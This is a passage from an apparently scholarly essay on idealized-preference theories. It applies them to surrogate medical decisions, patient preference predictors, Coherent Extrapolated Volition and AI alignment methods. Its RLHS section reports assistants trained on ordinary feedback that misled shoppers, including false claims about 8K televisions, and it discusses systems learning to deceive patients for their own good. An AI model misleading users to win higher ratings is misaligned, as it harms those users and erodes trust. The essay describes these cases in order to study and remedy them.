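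Phillips and Wendler drop the imaginary decision. On their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate chooses whatever best promotes the life that the patient valued while competent, including the influence the patient wanted to have on other people. Asking what the patient would have decided is only a rule of thumb. Suppose a patient who always avoided needles now needs intravenous antibiotics. If he valued a life without needles, that counts against the drip, but if he merely panicked at the sight of them and is now unconscious, his past avoidance counts for very little. Because the approach relies on values the patient actually had, nobody has to idealize him, and the conditional fallacy can't arise. But Phillips and Wendler limit the approach to patients who were once competent.

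### Karen Quinlan

In April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, who was 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. The brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, with no awareness of her surroundings, and doctors put her on a respirator. When they declined to remove it, her father asked the courts for authority to have it disconnected.

In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court had no doubt that Karen Quinlan could herself decide to stop the respirator if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and understood that her condition was irreversible. The court stipulated that the interval would not change the prognosis of the condition to which she would soon return. This keeps her lucidity from changing the situation she is judging. Otherwise she would have good reason to keep the respirator, since having woken once, she might wake again.

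The advice model asks what a competent Karen in one possible world would want for the unconscious Karen in another, so nobody would need to stipulate the prognosis. The court's lucid Karen is in the world where she is on the respirator, and she chooses for her own next few months, as Emma chose on her lucid Monday for the following Tuesday. The two methods would probably give the same answer. However, a lucid interval could itself affect what Karen wanted. She could use it to say goodbye to her parents, which might make her readier to die.

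The judges used the lucid interval to show that Karen had a right to refuse treatment. On what her father should do, they said that the guardian and family should give their "best judgment" on whether she would exercise that right "in these circumstances". The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, combines the two passages and describes the test as what the patient, if miraculously competent, would want done in the circumstances. The words "want done" make this test very close to the advice model.

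Karen's actual opinions had little effect on the result. The court found her past conversations with friends too weak as evidence of what she would have chosen. It trusted her family's judgment instead, and added that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves or those closest to them. Doctors could withdraw the respirator only if they and a hospital ethics committee saw no reasonable possibility that she would return to a "cognitive, sapient state".

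### Joseph Saikewicz

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) concerned a man of 67 with a profound intellectual disability. He had a mental age of under three, communicated by gestures and grunts, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. In 1976 doctors found he had a fatal form of leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, and relatively painlessly. Most competent people in his position chose chemotherapy, but a lower court ordered doctors not to give it to him. The Supreme Judicial Court approved this order in July 1976 and explained its reasons the following year. Saikewicz died in September 1976.

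The judges held that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, "but taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The qualification matters because a competent Saikewicz would know why the drugs made him ill, and the hope of remission would help him to bear it. The actual man would feel pain and fear without knowing why, and nurses might have to restrain him for the injections. The treatment would be worse for him than for his competent self, just as the queen sacrifice would turn out worse for Ines than for Ines+.

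Taken literally, the formula is contradictory, because a competent man has no present incompetency to take into account. The judges seem to have meant that we should ask what a competent Saikewicz would want doctors to do for the incompetent one. They had reached something like the advice model seventeen years before Smith published *The Moral Problem*.

The judges also discussed how to interpret the fact that most people choose chemotherapy. They thought a fair comparison would require telling people only that something unfamiliar and painful was going to happen to them, perhaps in strange surroundings and under restraint, for benefits they could not understand. Nearly everyone would surely refuse, but they would refuse a complete cure for the same reason, as small children refuse injections. This comparison allows for Saikewicz's suffering but leaves out the information anyone would need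 to judge whether the suffering was worth it. The court's official test is better because the competent Saikewicz knows about both the suffering and the benefits.

The main criticism of the judgment is that Saikewicz had never been competent. Karen Quinlan had friends, beliefs and plans before her accident, so her family had some evidence of what she would have wanted. Nobody could say whether Saikewicz would have been brave or fearful, or religious, if he had understood illness and death. A surrogate who imagines him competent has to invent most of his character, and can therefore attribute almost any wish to him.

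The judges admitted that they might have to rely more on objective criteria in Saikewicz's case, but denied that they had to stop trying to fit the decision to his own values and desires. A defender could follow Tubert and let the imaginary advisor take as given only the desires that Saikewicz had, such as not wanting to be hurt or frightened. This avoids inventing a character for him, but the advisor then considers much the same question as someone who asks what is best for him. In fact, the guardian whom the lower court had appointed to represent him cited his fear, his pain and the small prospect of benefit, and concluded that not treating him "would be in his best interests".

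Massachusetts law nevertheless keeps the two standards apart. According to *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a court may not authorize a treatment merely because it would be in the patient's best interests. This protects someone who, while competent, firmly refused a treatment that would have helped her. But it is hard to see what the rule adds for someone who never had a view. It may even be risky, because the competent person a court imagines can want things that don't benefit the actual patient. The Massachusetts judges cited a 1969 case in which a Kentucky court let surgeons remove a kidney from an incompetent donor. The court presumed that he would consent if competent, since the transplant would benefit him as well as the recipient. Even without that benefit, a surrogate could have supposed that he would consent out of generosity.

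### How well relatives predict

Even if a patient was once competent, the surrogate has to work out what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations where they could no longer decide, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one situation, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and could not breathe without a machine. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers.

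Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019). Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) collects studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment, in which the median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. In one of these studies, from 1997, however, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a member of the study team.

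Percentages like these can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered treatments for an imagined stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 1 when two sets of answers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.18 for this choice and −0.02 for a choice about joining one type of clinical trial.

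*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) goes further, claiming that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That claim fits the stroke study better than it fits the review, in which a coin toss would have been right about half the time. Some of the errors may come from surrogates' own wishes rather than from ignorance of the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people thought they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

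All these studies compare the surrogate's prediction with what the patient said while competent. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made* acknowledges that researchers cannot find out what incapacitated patients want. The earlier answer is also an imperfect guide to the patient's later views, since *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A surrogate who disagrees with the patient's earlier answer may therefore be right about what an informed patient would want now.

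### Predicting patients' choices by computer

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical program to estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes the data it would need. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. The program would then base its estimate on the answers of people similar to the patient. Some evidence suggests that even basic demographic facts would allow it to predict preferences as accurately as human surrogates.

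Critics replied that a patient's own values should guide her treatment, not statistics about people like her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a personalized version. Developers would take a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, and train it further on material about the patient, which could include interviews, questionnaires, health records, emails and social media posts.

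Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues are working on the system they proposed, but as of April 2026 nobody had completed and formally tested it, according to their paper *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The paper also describes a similar prototype that other researchers, including two critics of the proposal, built with somewhat different methods. The prototype was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which its developers consider equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. That is hardly more than the 68 per cent in the review, and the two figures come from different patients and questions. In a study outside medicine, a language model personalized with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy. Earp and colleagues expect such abilities to carry over to medical choices, but this is still a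 hypothesis, and they have an interest in it because they proposed the system.

We also need to know which question such a program would answer. Suppose Elena, at 60, says in a survey that she would refuse any treatment for leukaemia if she had dementia, because she remembers how her aunt suffered during chemotherapy. At 80 she has severe dementia and leukaemia. Her doctors can offer a demanding course of drugs in hospital or milder tablets at home. If Elena were competent and knew how much the drugs had improved, she would choose the hospital course for herself. But she would want the Elena with dementia to have the tablets, because she would know that this Elena would be terrified in hospital.

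A program that predicts Elena's past opinion will recommend no treatment. One that predicts the informed Elena's choice for herself will recommend the hospital. Only a program that predicts what the informed Elena would want done for the patient now will recommend the tablets. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences that patients held or endorsed when they were last autonomous. In their example, the program finds an email that a patient wrote in 1990 to someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke. The patient said that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that. The email is evidence, perhaps good evidence, of his past opinion, but he may have known little about strokes.

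Predicting past opinions avoids the conditional fallacy. The usual survey question asks a competent person what she would want for a self who has lost competence, so one self chooses on behalf of another, as on the advice model. But nobody has corrected the competent person's mistakes. Elena's survey answer takes her dementia into account but still depends on outdated memories of her aunt. Researchers could reduce this problem by explaining the treatments before asking for preferences. They could not fully inform anyone about severe dementia, because people who have it can't describe it well enough for others to know what it is like.

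Checking a program's answers would also be difficult. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions with what competent people say they would want, and with what patients said shortly before losing the ability to decide. These checks would mostly measure how well the program predicts past opinions. Patients who recover could provide further evidence, but Earp and colleagues note that illness may have changed what they want. A language model might also drift towards the opinions most common in its general training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that the right training choices could solve.

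Relatives might not follow a program's prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of using statistical predictors. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision.

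Earp and colleagues also mention a suggestion that would let the patient correct the program's prediction: while she is still competent, the program could draft an advance directive for her to approve or change. If Elena had gone through such a draft with a doctor when she was 60, the doctor could have told her that chemotherapy had improved since her aunt's day, but neither of them could have known which drugs would be available when she was 80.

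## Idealized selves as a target for AI

A patient preference predictor would estimate which of a few possible treatments one person wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar target for an AI that would act for everyone. He worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was asking what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human. He thought simple goals would be disastrous. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A list of moral principles would leave out much that people care about, and the programmers who wrote it might be wrong about morality. He therefore proposed that the AI work out what people would wish for if they were better informed and more thoughtful, and act on that.

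### Fred and the two boxes

His basic example resembles Williams's bottle of petrol. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was could help by telling Fred, by handing him box B, or by quietly moving the diamond into box A. Or they could let Fred make the mistake, to teach him to choose more carefully.

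Yudkowsky describes in four ways what is wrong with simply handing Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. Only the last description uses an idealized self. The third relies on what Fred actually wants, as Hubin's theory does with the petrol drinker, and the first two rely on how Fred himself would react. All four favour box B, so the example doesn't show that we need the idealized self.

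The descriptions give different results if Fred would rather guess which box holds the diamond than have someone hand it to him. If he knew where it was, he couldn't guess, so he would take box B. An AI that treated this choice as Fred's volition would spoil his game. But a Fred who knew where the diamond was could still advise us to let the actual Fred guess.

### Whose situation the improved people judge

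Yudkowsky summarizes coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. An AI that followed CEV would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, and would give more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones.

His explanations of the first two clauses resemble the example model. If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B. If someone with an elaborate scheme for reaching a banana thought for another week, she would prefer a simpler one. In both cases we learn what the improved person would choose for themselves, and that choice suits the actual person because the improvement changes little else about them.

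But Yudkowsky ultimately wants the AI to find out what code humanity would want it to run, and that code will run in the actual world, among people who still know little and think slowly. He also doesn't want the AI to do things in people's name that their future selves will predictably regret. Improved people who answered such questions would be giving advice, so CEV is best read overall as an advice model. He never says, however, that the improved people must judge for people who remain unimproved, and his third clause shows why the omission matters.

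That clause concerns people becoming more like who they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated less, he would reject the killing and be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

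That seems right, but the gentler Fred might also be happy to go on a week's fishing trip with Steve. If the AI arranged the trip for the actual Fred, Steve would be in danger. This is the squash player's case again, except that the idealization comes from Fred's own wish to be a better person. The gentler Fred gives the right answer only if the AI asks him what the actual Fred should do. He would then want the actual Fred to stay well away from Steve.

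Under CEV, people's wishes should also be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky explains that the AI should first ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, and only then ask what his extrapolated volition wants. Like Rosati's two-tier internalism, this gives Fred some say over his idealization. He could exclude his hatred, or a strange new desire to count blades of grass. But this rule settles only which of Fred's desires the improved Fred keeps, not whose situation the improved Fred judges. If Fred asks the AI to leave out his hatred, he gets the improved Fred who would enjoy the fishing trip.

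It is also unclear which Fred should decide what to exclude. The actual Fred may misunderstand himself, and the improved Fred doesn't exist until someone has decided how to improve him. Joe Carlsmith's "On the Limits of Idealized Values" raises this difficulty for idealization in general. Different ways of improving a person may produce different values, and choosing between them seems to require a view about what matters. Carlsmith thinks people can choose to treat various hypothetical selves as authorities, but doubts that any of them has a privileged authority. On his view, Fred could refuse to defer to a hypothetical self whose wants came only from the improvement.

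Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He thinks that if Fred came from a society that had never heard of computers and then studied for years, different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs. He calls this unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to leave options open when there is a lot of it.

### Cheesecake and distance

Yudkowsky also saw that improved people might want things that are no use to actual people. He measures the "distance" of a wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self. He gives more distant wishes less weight, and the weight falls much faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's far-future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He would not encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, though he would probably stop them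 from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

This would help with some spurious wants. If it took Greta+ years of training to prefer the expensive wine, the AI would be slow to buy it for Greta. But distance doesn't detect missing wants. Karim+ sees no point in the test because he knows which condition Karim has. If someone explained this to Karim, he would agree at once to skip the test and take drug A. That wish has almost no distance, because the explanation gives Karim the information he was missing.

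The AI could also accept a bad prohibition. If Ruth+ thought a life as limited as Ruth's was not worth living, she might object to people having such lives, and the AI would give an objection more weight than a positive request. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says he now regards these rules about weight as features of a pleasant world to live in, and that the AI's starting procedure might not include them.

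### Defining what is good and estimating it

CEV is similar enough to ideal-advisor accounts that the same counterexamples should apply. One reply is that CEV has a different purpose. Railton and Smith wanted to say what a person's good or reasons consist in, so a single hypothetical counterexample is enough to refute them. An AI only needs an accurate enough way to find out what is good for people. On this view, it matters little if the method would fail for Emma, since nobody has her brain condition.

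Some of what Yudkowsky says supports this reply. He calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that the programmers need not get exactly right. Its main task would be to find out what procedure people would want instead, and it could then replace itself. He also says that if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should wait and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

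However, Yudkowsky (2004) rejected a similar suggestion in a mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. A correspondent had described collective volition as data the AI would use to help work out what humans want. Yudkowsky replied that it was not data, and that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". If so, the extrapolated wishes are the target itself, and the AI has no independent standard for correcting them when they are wrong.

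Even if CEV is only a method of estimation, the reply covers only rare or random errors, and the conditional fallacy can produce frequent, systematic ones. People who already know everything relevant never need to find anything out, so an AI that relied on their wants would consistently undervalue medical tests, trial periods, second opinions and asking its user questions. Better modelling would not help, because an AI with a perfect model of Karim+ would never recommend the test, while one with a crude model might do so by accident.

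Estimating a person's improved wants is also difficult because she has many possible improved selves, depending on when in her life the improvement starts and how it goes. Sobel raised this objection to ideal-advisor theories. One answer, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to simulate several of these selves and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This doesn't help Karim if every member knows his condition, since they would all vote for drug A. A parliament of improved Ruths might likewise agree that Ruth's life was not worth living.

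The parliament works better if its members' beliefs reflect the AI's uncertainty. Suppose half of them believe that Karim has the first condition and half that he has the second. Using the earlier values, one half rates drug A at 100 and drug B at 0, and the other half rates them the opposite way. Both rate the test at 90 and drug C at 70. If they tossed a coin between drugs A and B, each half could expect only 50, so they have good reason to compromise on the test. Karim+ gave the same answer when he had to choose one instruction for a hundred patients. This compromise depends on the members' ignorance, so a theorist who wanted every member to be fully informed could not use it.

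### What an informed user would want the AI to do

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things that an AI could follow, mostly considering one person and one AI rather than humanity as a whole: the person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what her behaviour shows she prefers), informed preferences, interests and values. An AI that follows informed preferences does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed".

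This wording already has the form of advice, because it is about what the informed person wants the AI to do, not what she would do herself. Suppose Tomas has an AI that books restaurants. If it booked whatever Tomas+ would choose for his own dinner, it would avoid the place with the unique dish, since Tomas+ already knows the taste and doesn't want it again. But Tomas+ would want the AI to book a table there for Tomas.

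The wording is ambiguous about whom the AI acts for. If Tomas were informed, the AI would be working for an informed Tomas, who would want it to book somewhere else. We can fix this by adding that the AI acts for the person as he actually is. Even then, the formula gives the wrong result for Karim, because his informed self would want the AI to order drug A rather than arrange a test.

Gabriel also objects that an AI following informed preferences would have to correct the preferences it observed, so it could no longer rely on observation alone. Another objection is that someone could be well informed and good at choosing means and still have any goal, including harming themselves or others. Some philosophers hold that a rational person would also choose worthwhile goals, which would rule out a life spent counting blades of grass, but there is little agreement about which goals are worthwhile.

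He prefers to align AI with moral principles that are fair to people who disagree about morality and that those people could endorse on reflection. The second condition is a modest idealization, and it would matter if reflection removed the disagreements that the principles were supposed to manage.

### Extrapolating a whole population

Philosophers who base morality on an imagined agreement have already met this problem. Suikkanen objects that Southwood's perfectly rational deliberators would have no use for a rule against coercion. Southwood has two replies. First, the deliberators might change, and a rule could make it less likely that anyone would become tempted by coercion. Second, rules express values as well as influencing behavior, so a ban on torture expresses something about the status of persons even where torture is very unlikely. Suikkanen asks whose values the rule against coercion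 would express. If they are ours, then right and wrong depend on our own moral commitments. If they are the deliberators' values, he sees no way to know what those are except by consulting our own.

The first reply avoids this dilemma but is fairly weak. If the deliberators are very unlikely to change, the rule has little value to them, perhaps too little to justify even the small effort of teaching it. Southwood prefers a counterexample in which the deliberators would adopt a rule that we should not. They would probably agree to settle every dispute by long, perfectly rational discussion with everyone concerned. Actual people often don't have time for this and can't bring everyone together, and if they tried, the loudest person would probably win. This example is more convincing because it doesn't depend on whether people need rules that nobody breaks.

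CEV has one advantage over such theories because Yudkowsky looks for wishes that cohere rather than an agreement. People can have wishes about how others live, so the improved people can consider actual humanity directly. They would know that actual people coerce one another and would want rules to stop them. The fallacy returns if the AI instead applies to actual people the rules that the improved people would want for themselves.

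An AI that looks for coherence among people's idealized wishes could easily make this mistake. Suppose two villages have fought for years over a well. If the villagers grew up together for long enough, they would be happy to share it, and the AI would find that their idealized wishes agreed. But if it then sent everyone to the well at the same time, they would fight again. The idealized villagers would probably want the actual ones to use the well at different times until they got on better.

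Suikkanen's second example is about becoming a better person. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. On a standard reading, we compare worlds that each have a single moral code, adopted by everyone, and ask which code leaves nobody with a serious complaint that another code would avoid. This explains why coercion is wrong, because a code that allowed it would have victims. But suppose Rick, who lies, cheats and steals, wants to become a better person and sees an advertisement for a course in virtue. It seems that he ought to take it. In the worlds we are comparing, everyone is already virtuous enough, so a rule requiring such courses would apply to nobody. A code without the rule would be slightly easier to learn, so the theory implies that Rick need not take the course.

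To repair the theory, Suikkanen includes in each code the rules for teaching it to the next generation and correcting people who fail to learn it. We then compare the codes at the level of acceptance this teaching would achieve. Getting everyone to accept a code would require education so intrusive that people would have serious complaints about it. So even with the best code, some people, like Rick, would not accept it, and the code has rules to help them.

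CEV needs a similar repair, because it asks what people would want if they had grown up further together. Yudkowsky hopes the AI will detect practices that later generations would condemn as people now condemn slavery, and he suggests sending children to school as a possible example. Improved people might object to schools because they had discovered something terrible about them, or because they learned so easily that schools seemed pointless. The second reason wouldn't apply to actual children, so the AI would have to find out why improved people objected before closing any schools, especially if it gave extra weight to objections.

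One can also make too much allowance for people as they are, a mistake Southwood calls the concessional fallacy. His example is a code that requires little of the affluent because most of them give little to charity. He distinguishes what people won't do from what they wouldn't do even if they had agreed to a rule requiring it. People who accepted a rule about giving would be disposed to follow it, so the fact that people give little now is not a reason against the rule. A rule requiring something they couldn't do, such as bowling a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour, would be different.

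An AI acting on a population's extrapolated wishes can use only part of this answer. Southwood imagines people as having accepted the rule, but actual people would not have accepted whatever the AI decided on their behalf. If the AI assumed that they would comply, its plan might fail, and if it took their present behaviour as fixed, it would ask too little of them. It would need to predict what people would do if it explained the plan and asked them to join in.

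### Two positions from 2026

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) rejects both extrapolated wishes and people's actual preferences as targets for AI. It cites an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An AI that reflected local preferences could end up endorsing such punishment. The paper proposes that an AI should aim to solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could otherwise adapt to different cultures and values.

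Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because what humanity would want is still the standard of correctness, and an AI would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation to meet it. Their complaint that nobody can find out what improved people would want is separate from the conditional fallacy. Their own proposal also involves some idealization, since they describe their standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. They also recommend that AI systems learn "what humans would prefer given accurate information about consequences". Karim would prefer drug A if he had accurate information about the consequences of each drug, so a system that learned this preference would again miss the value of the test.

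Kazeev and Phan's limit on dishonesty deals with a problem that the advice model doesn't raise for philosophers, because A+ never speaks to A, whereas an AI may have to. They point out that a system rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They would forbid such deception however good the outcome. The man with the sugar pill is a hard case, because his idealized self presumably wants nobody to tell him what is in it. If he asked the AI whether the pill contained a painkiller, it could serve his idealized self only by lying or evading the question. Even if the advice model is right about what is good for him, there are reasons not to build an AI that does whatever his idealized self would want.

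Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, are more willing to have AI improve people's lives. Their group includes researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build AI that helps people flourish. A user may authorize a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, but they insist that nobody should define those goals for her. Marek, for example, could ask an AI to help him smoke less because he wants to be someone who doesn't smoke.

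This approach goes beyond what a person wants at the moment without appealing to an idealized self, so it avoids the conditional fallacy. But it gives up some of the correction that full-information accounts were meant to provide. Suppose a man wrongly believes that he is nearly bankrupt and has made thrift his main aim. If he authorized an AI to stop him from spending money, the AI would be helping him act on a mistake.

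Yudkowsky recommends something close to this restraint between friends. A person should act on a friend's extrapolated wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful AI. He thinks it would be little better than murder for a genie to warn Fred that his wish was deadly and then grant it because Fred insisted. The thrifty man's AI has an easier choice, because it can show him his bank balance and let him decide again.

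## Idealized user models in working systems

An AI that shows the thrifty man his bank balance corrects his mistake directly, so nobody has to guess what he would want without it. Other systems rely on an idealized user model, a representation of what the user would want or choose if better informed or more reflective, though developers rarely call it that. The idealization may come from the goal developers write into the program, what raters learn before they judge its answers, or the wording of a survey question.

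Whether such a system can commit the conditional fallacy depends on whether its question follows the example model, the advice model, or a version of the advice model limited to the user's own evidence. Karim+ recommended the test only in the last form.

### Helping someone to coffee

Suppose a household robot learns what people want by watching what they do. Dana drinks coffee every morning, and the robot infers that coffee is worth getting. Dana would like the robot to bring her a cup, but if it copied her goal, it would pour one for itself.

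Assistance games formalize this difference. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant try to maximize the same reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Only the human knows the rule at the start, and the assistant must infer it from her behaviour. Both players score when the coffee is in Dana's hand, but not when it is in the robot's. Two groups of researchers introduced such games, as "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014 and as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016.

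The assistant looks for whatever would serve Dana's goals in her own situation. This has the form of advice but doesn't require an advisor. Because the assistant doesn't imagine a fully informed version of Dana, no idealization can distort her wants.

The games also give the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Dana wants coffee and a 40 per cent chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking subtracts 1 because it delays breakfast. Guessing coffee is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9, so the robot should ask. If it were 95 per cent sure of coffee, guessing would be worth 9.5 and it should bring coffee without asking. In this example Dana knows which drink she wants and the robot doesn't. Karim lacks the relevant information himself, and a machine that also lacked it would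 have the same reason to arrange his test.

The flaw can still enter in two places, one of which is the reward function. The usual set-up assumes that the human knows what she values, but people often don't. If a developer dealt with this by rewarding dinners that a fully informed Tomas would choose, the assistant would steer Tomas away from the unique dish he has never tasted.

The human player is also idealized. The best pair of strategies may require a human partner with abilities no real person has. Two perfect players might settle on a code in which Dana turns her cup's handle to the left when she wants decaf. A robot that planned for this Dana would misread the real one, who puts her cup down any way she likes. This is like giving Ines chess advice that only Ines+ could follow. *AssistanceZero* draws on methods for modelling how people actually behave, which should reduce the problem.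 *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) seeks methods guaranteed to reach the best pair of strategies, a guarantee that earlier algorithms lacked even when they worked well. Such a guarantee will presumably cover only humans who learn in the way the theory assumes.

Most of the early games took place on small grids and had around ten possible goals at most, with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The environment in *AssistanceZero* allows about 10<sup>400</sup> goals, which is much closer to the variety of things people ask for. But it doesn't show how an assistant should treat a user who is unsure what she wants.

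### Asking raters after they see what happened

Developers often train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong when the answers are advice. A rater who judges advice right away has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction. The assistant can therefore get better ratings by making people too hopeful.

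They tested this by training small language models to advise customers. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. Only the assistant could see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the maximum score was 1.

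When the assistant was trained with ordinary feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual results fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, though neither did.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to delay the rating. A second program simulates what the customer does next and whether the product meets her requirement, and the rater compares the two conversations only after receiving this information. In these experiments, a larger language model served as both simulator and rater. The simulator may make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her.

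Liang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of assistant with 200 people, who each received a requirement to shop for.

| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

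People liked both assistants equally well until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that judging an assistant too early rewards misleading advice, at least in a simple shop where someone else has decided what the customer needs.

Hindsight feedback has the form of advice, because a rater who knows how things turned out judges what the assistant told a customer who didn't. If the rater were instead asked what she would now ask for herself, she would have no use for an honest answer about, say, a television's resolution, because she already knows it.

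It is less clear whether the method respects the customer's evidence. In Liang and colleagues' theory, the goal is the average result over the outcomes possible in the simulator. Karim's test does well by that standard. But the raters only compare pairs of answers, and a comparison records which answer did better, not by how much. Suppose Karim's symptoms make the first condition 85 per cent likely. In 85 simulations out of 100, drug A would beat the test by 100 to 90, and a rater who had seen the outcome would prefer the advice to take drug A. In the other 15, drug A would lose by 0 to 90. On average the test scores 90 and drug A only 85, yet a program that learned from this comparison alone would tell Karim to skip the test.

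The shopping tasks could hardly reveal that error, because the assistant usually knew the facts and customers could easily ask about them. They also couldn't reveal a change in what customers valued, because the participants in this study all kept the requirement they started with. By contrast, a man who has become hooked on an online game may rate the advice to download it very highly, as Sidgwick's contented pig would approve of its own life.

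### Recommending what people would ideally read

Recommendation systems on social media mostly learn from clicks, likes and shares. A person may click on celebrity scandals all evening but wish she had read something else. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built one system to predict what people actually want to read and another to predict what they would ideally want to read.

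The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked two questions about each: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They used the answers to train models to predict both preferences for ten of the articles, based only on how likely a person was to read the other 42 now or save them for later. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts, and each was recommended one of the ten articles. This was either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two systems would have picked different articles.

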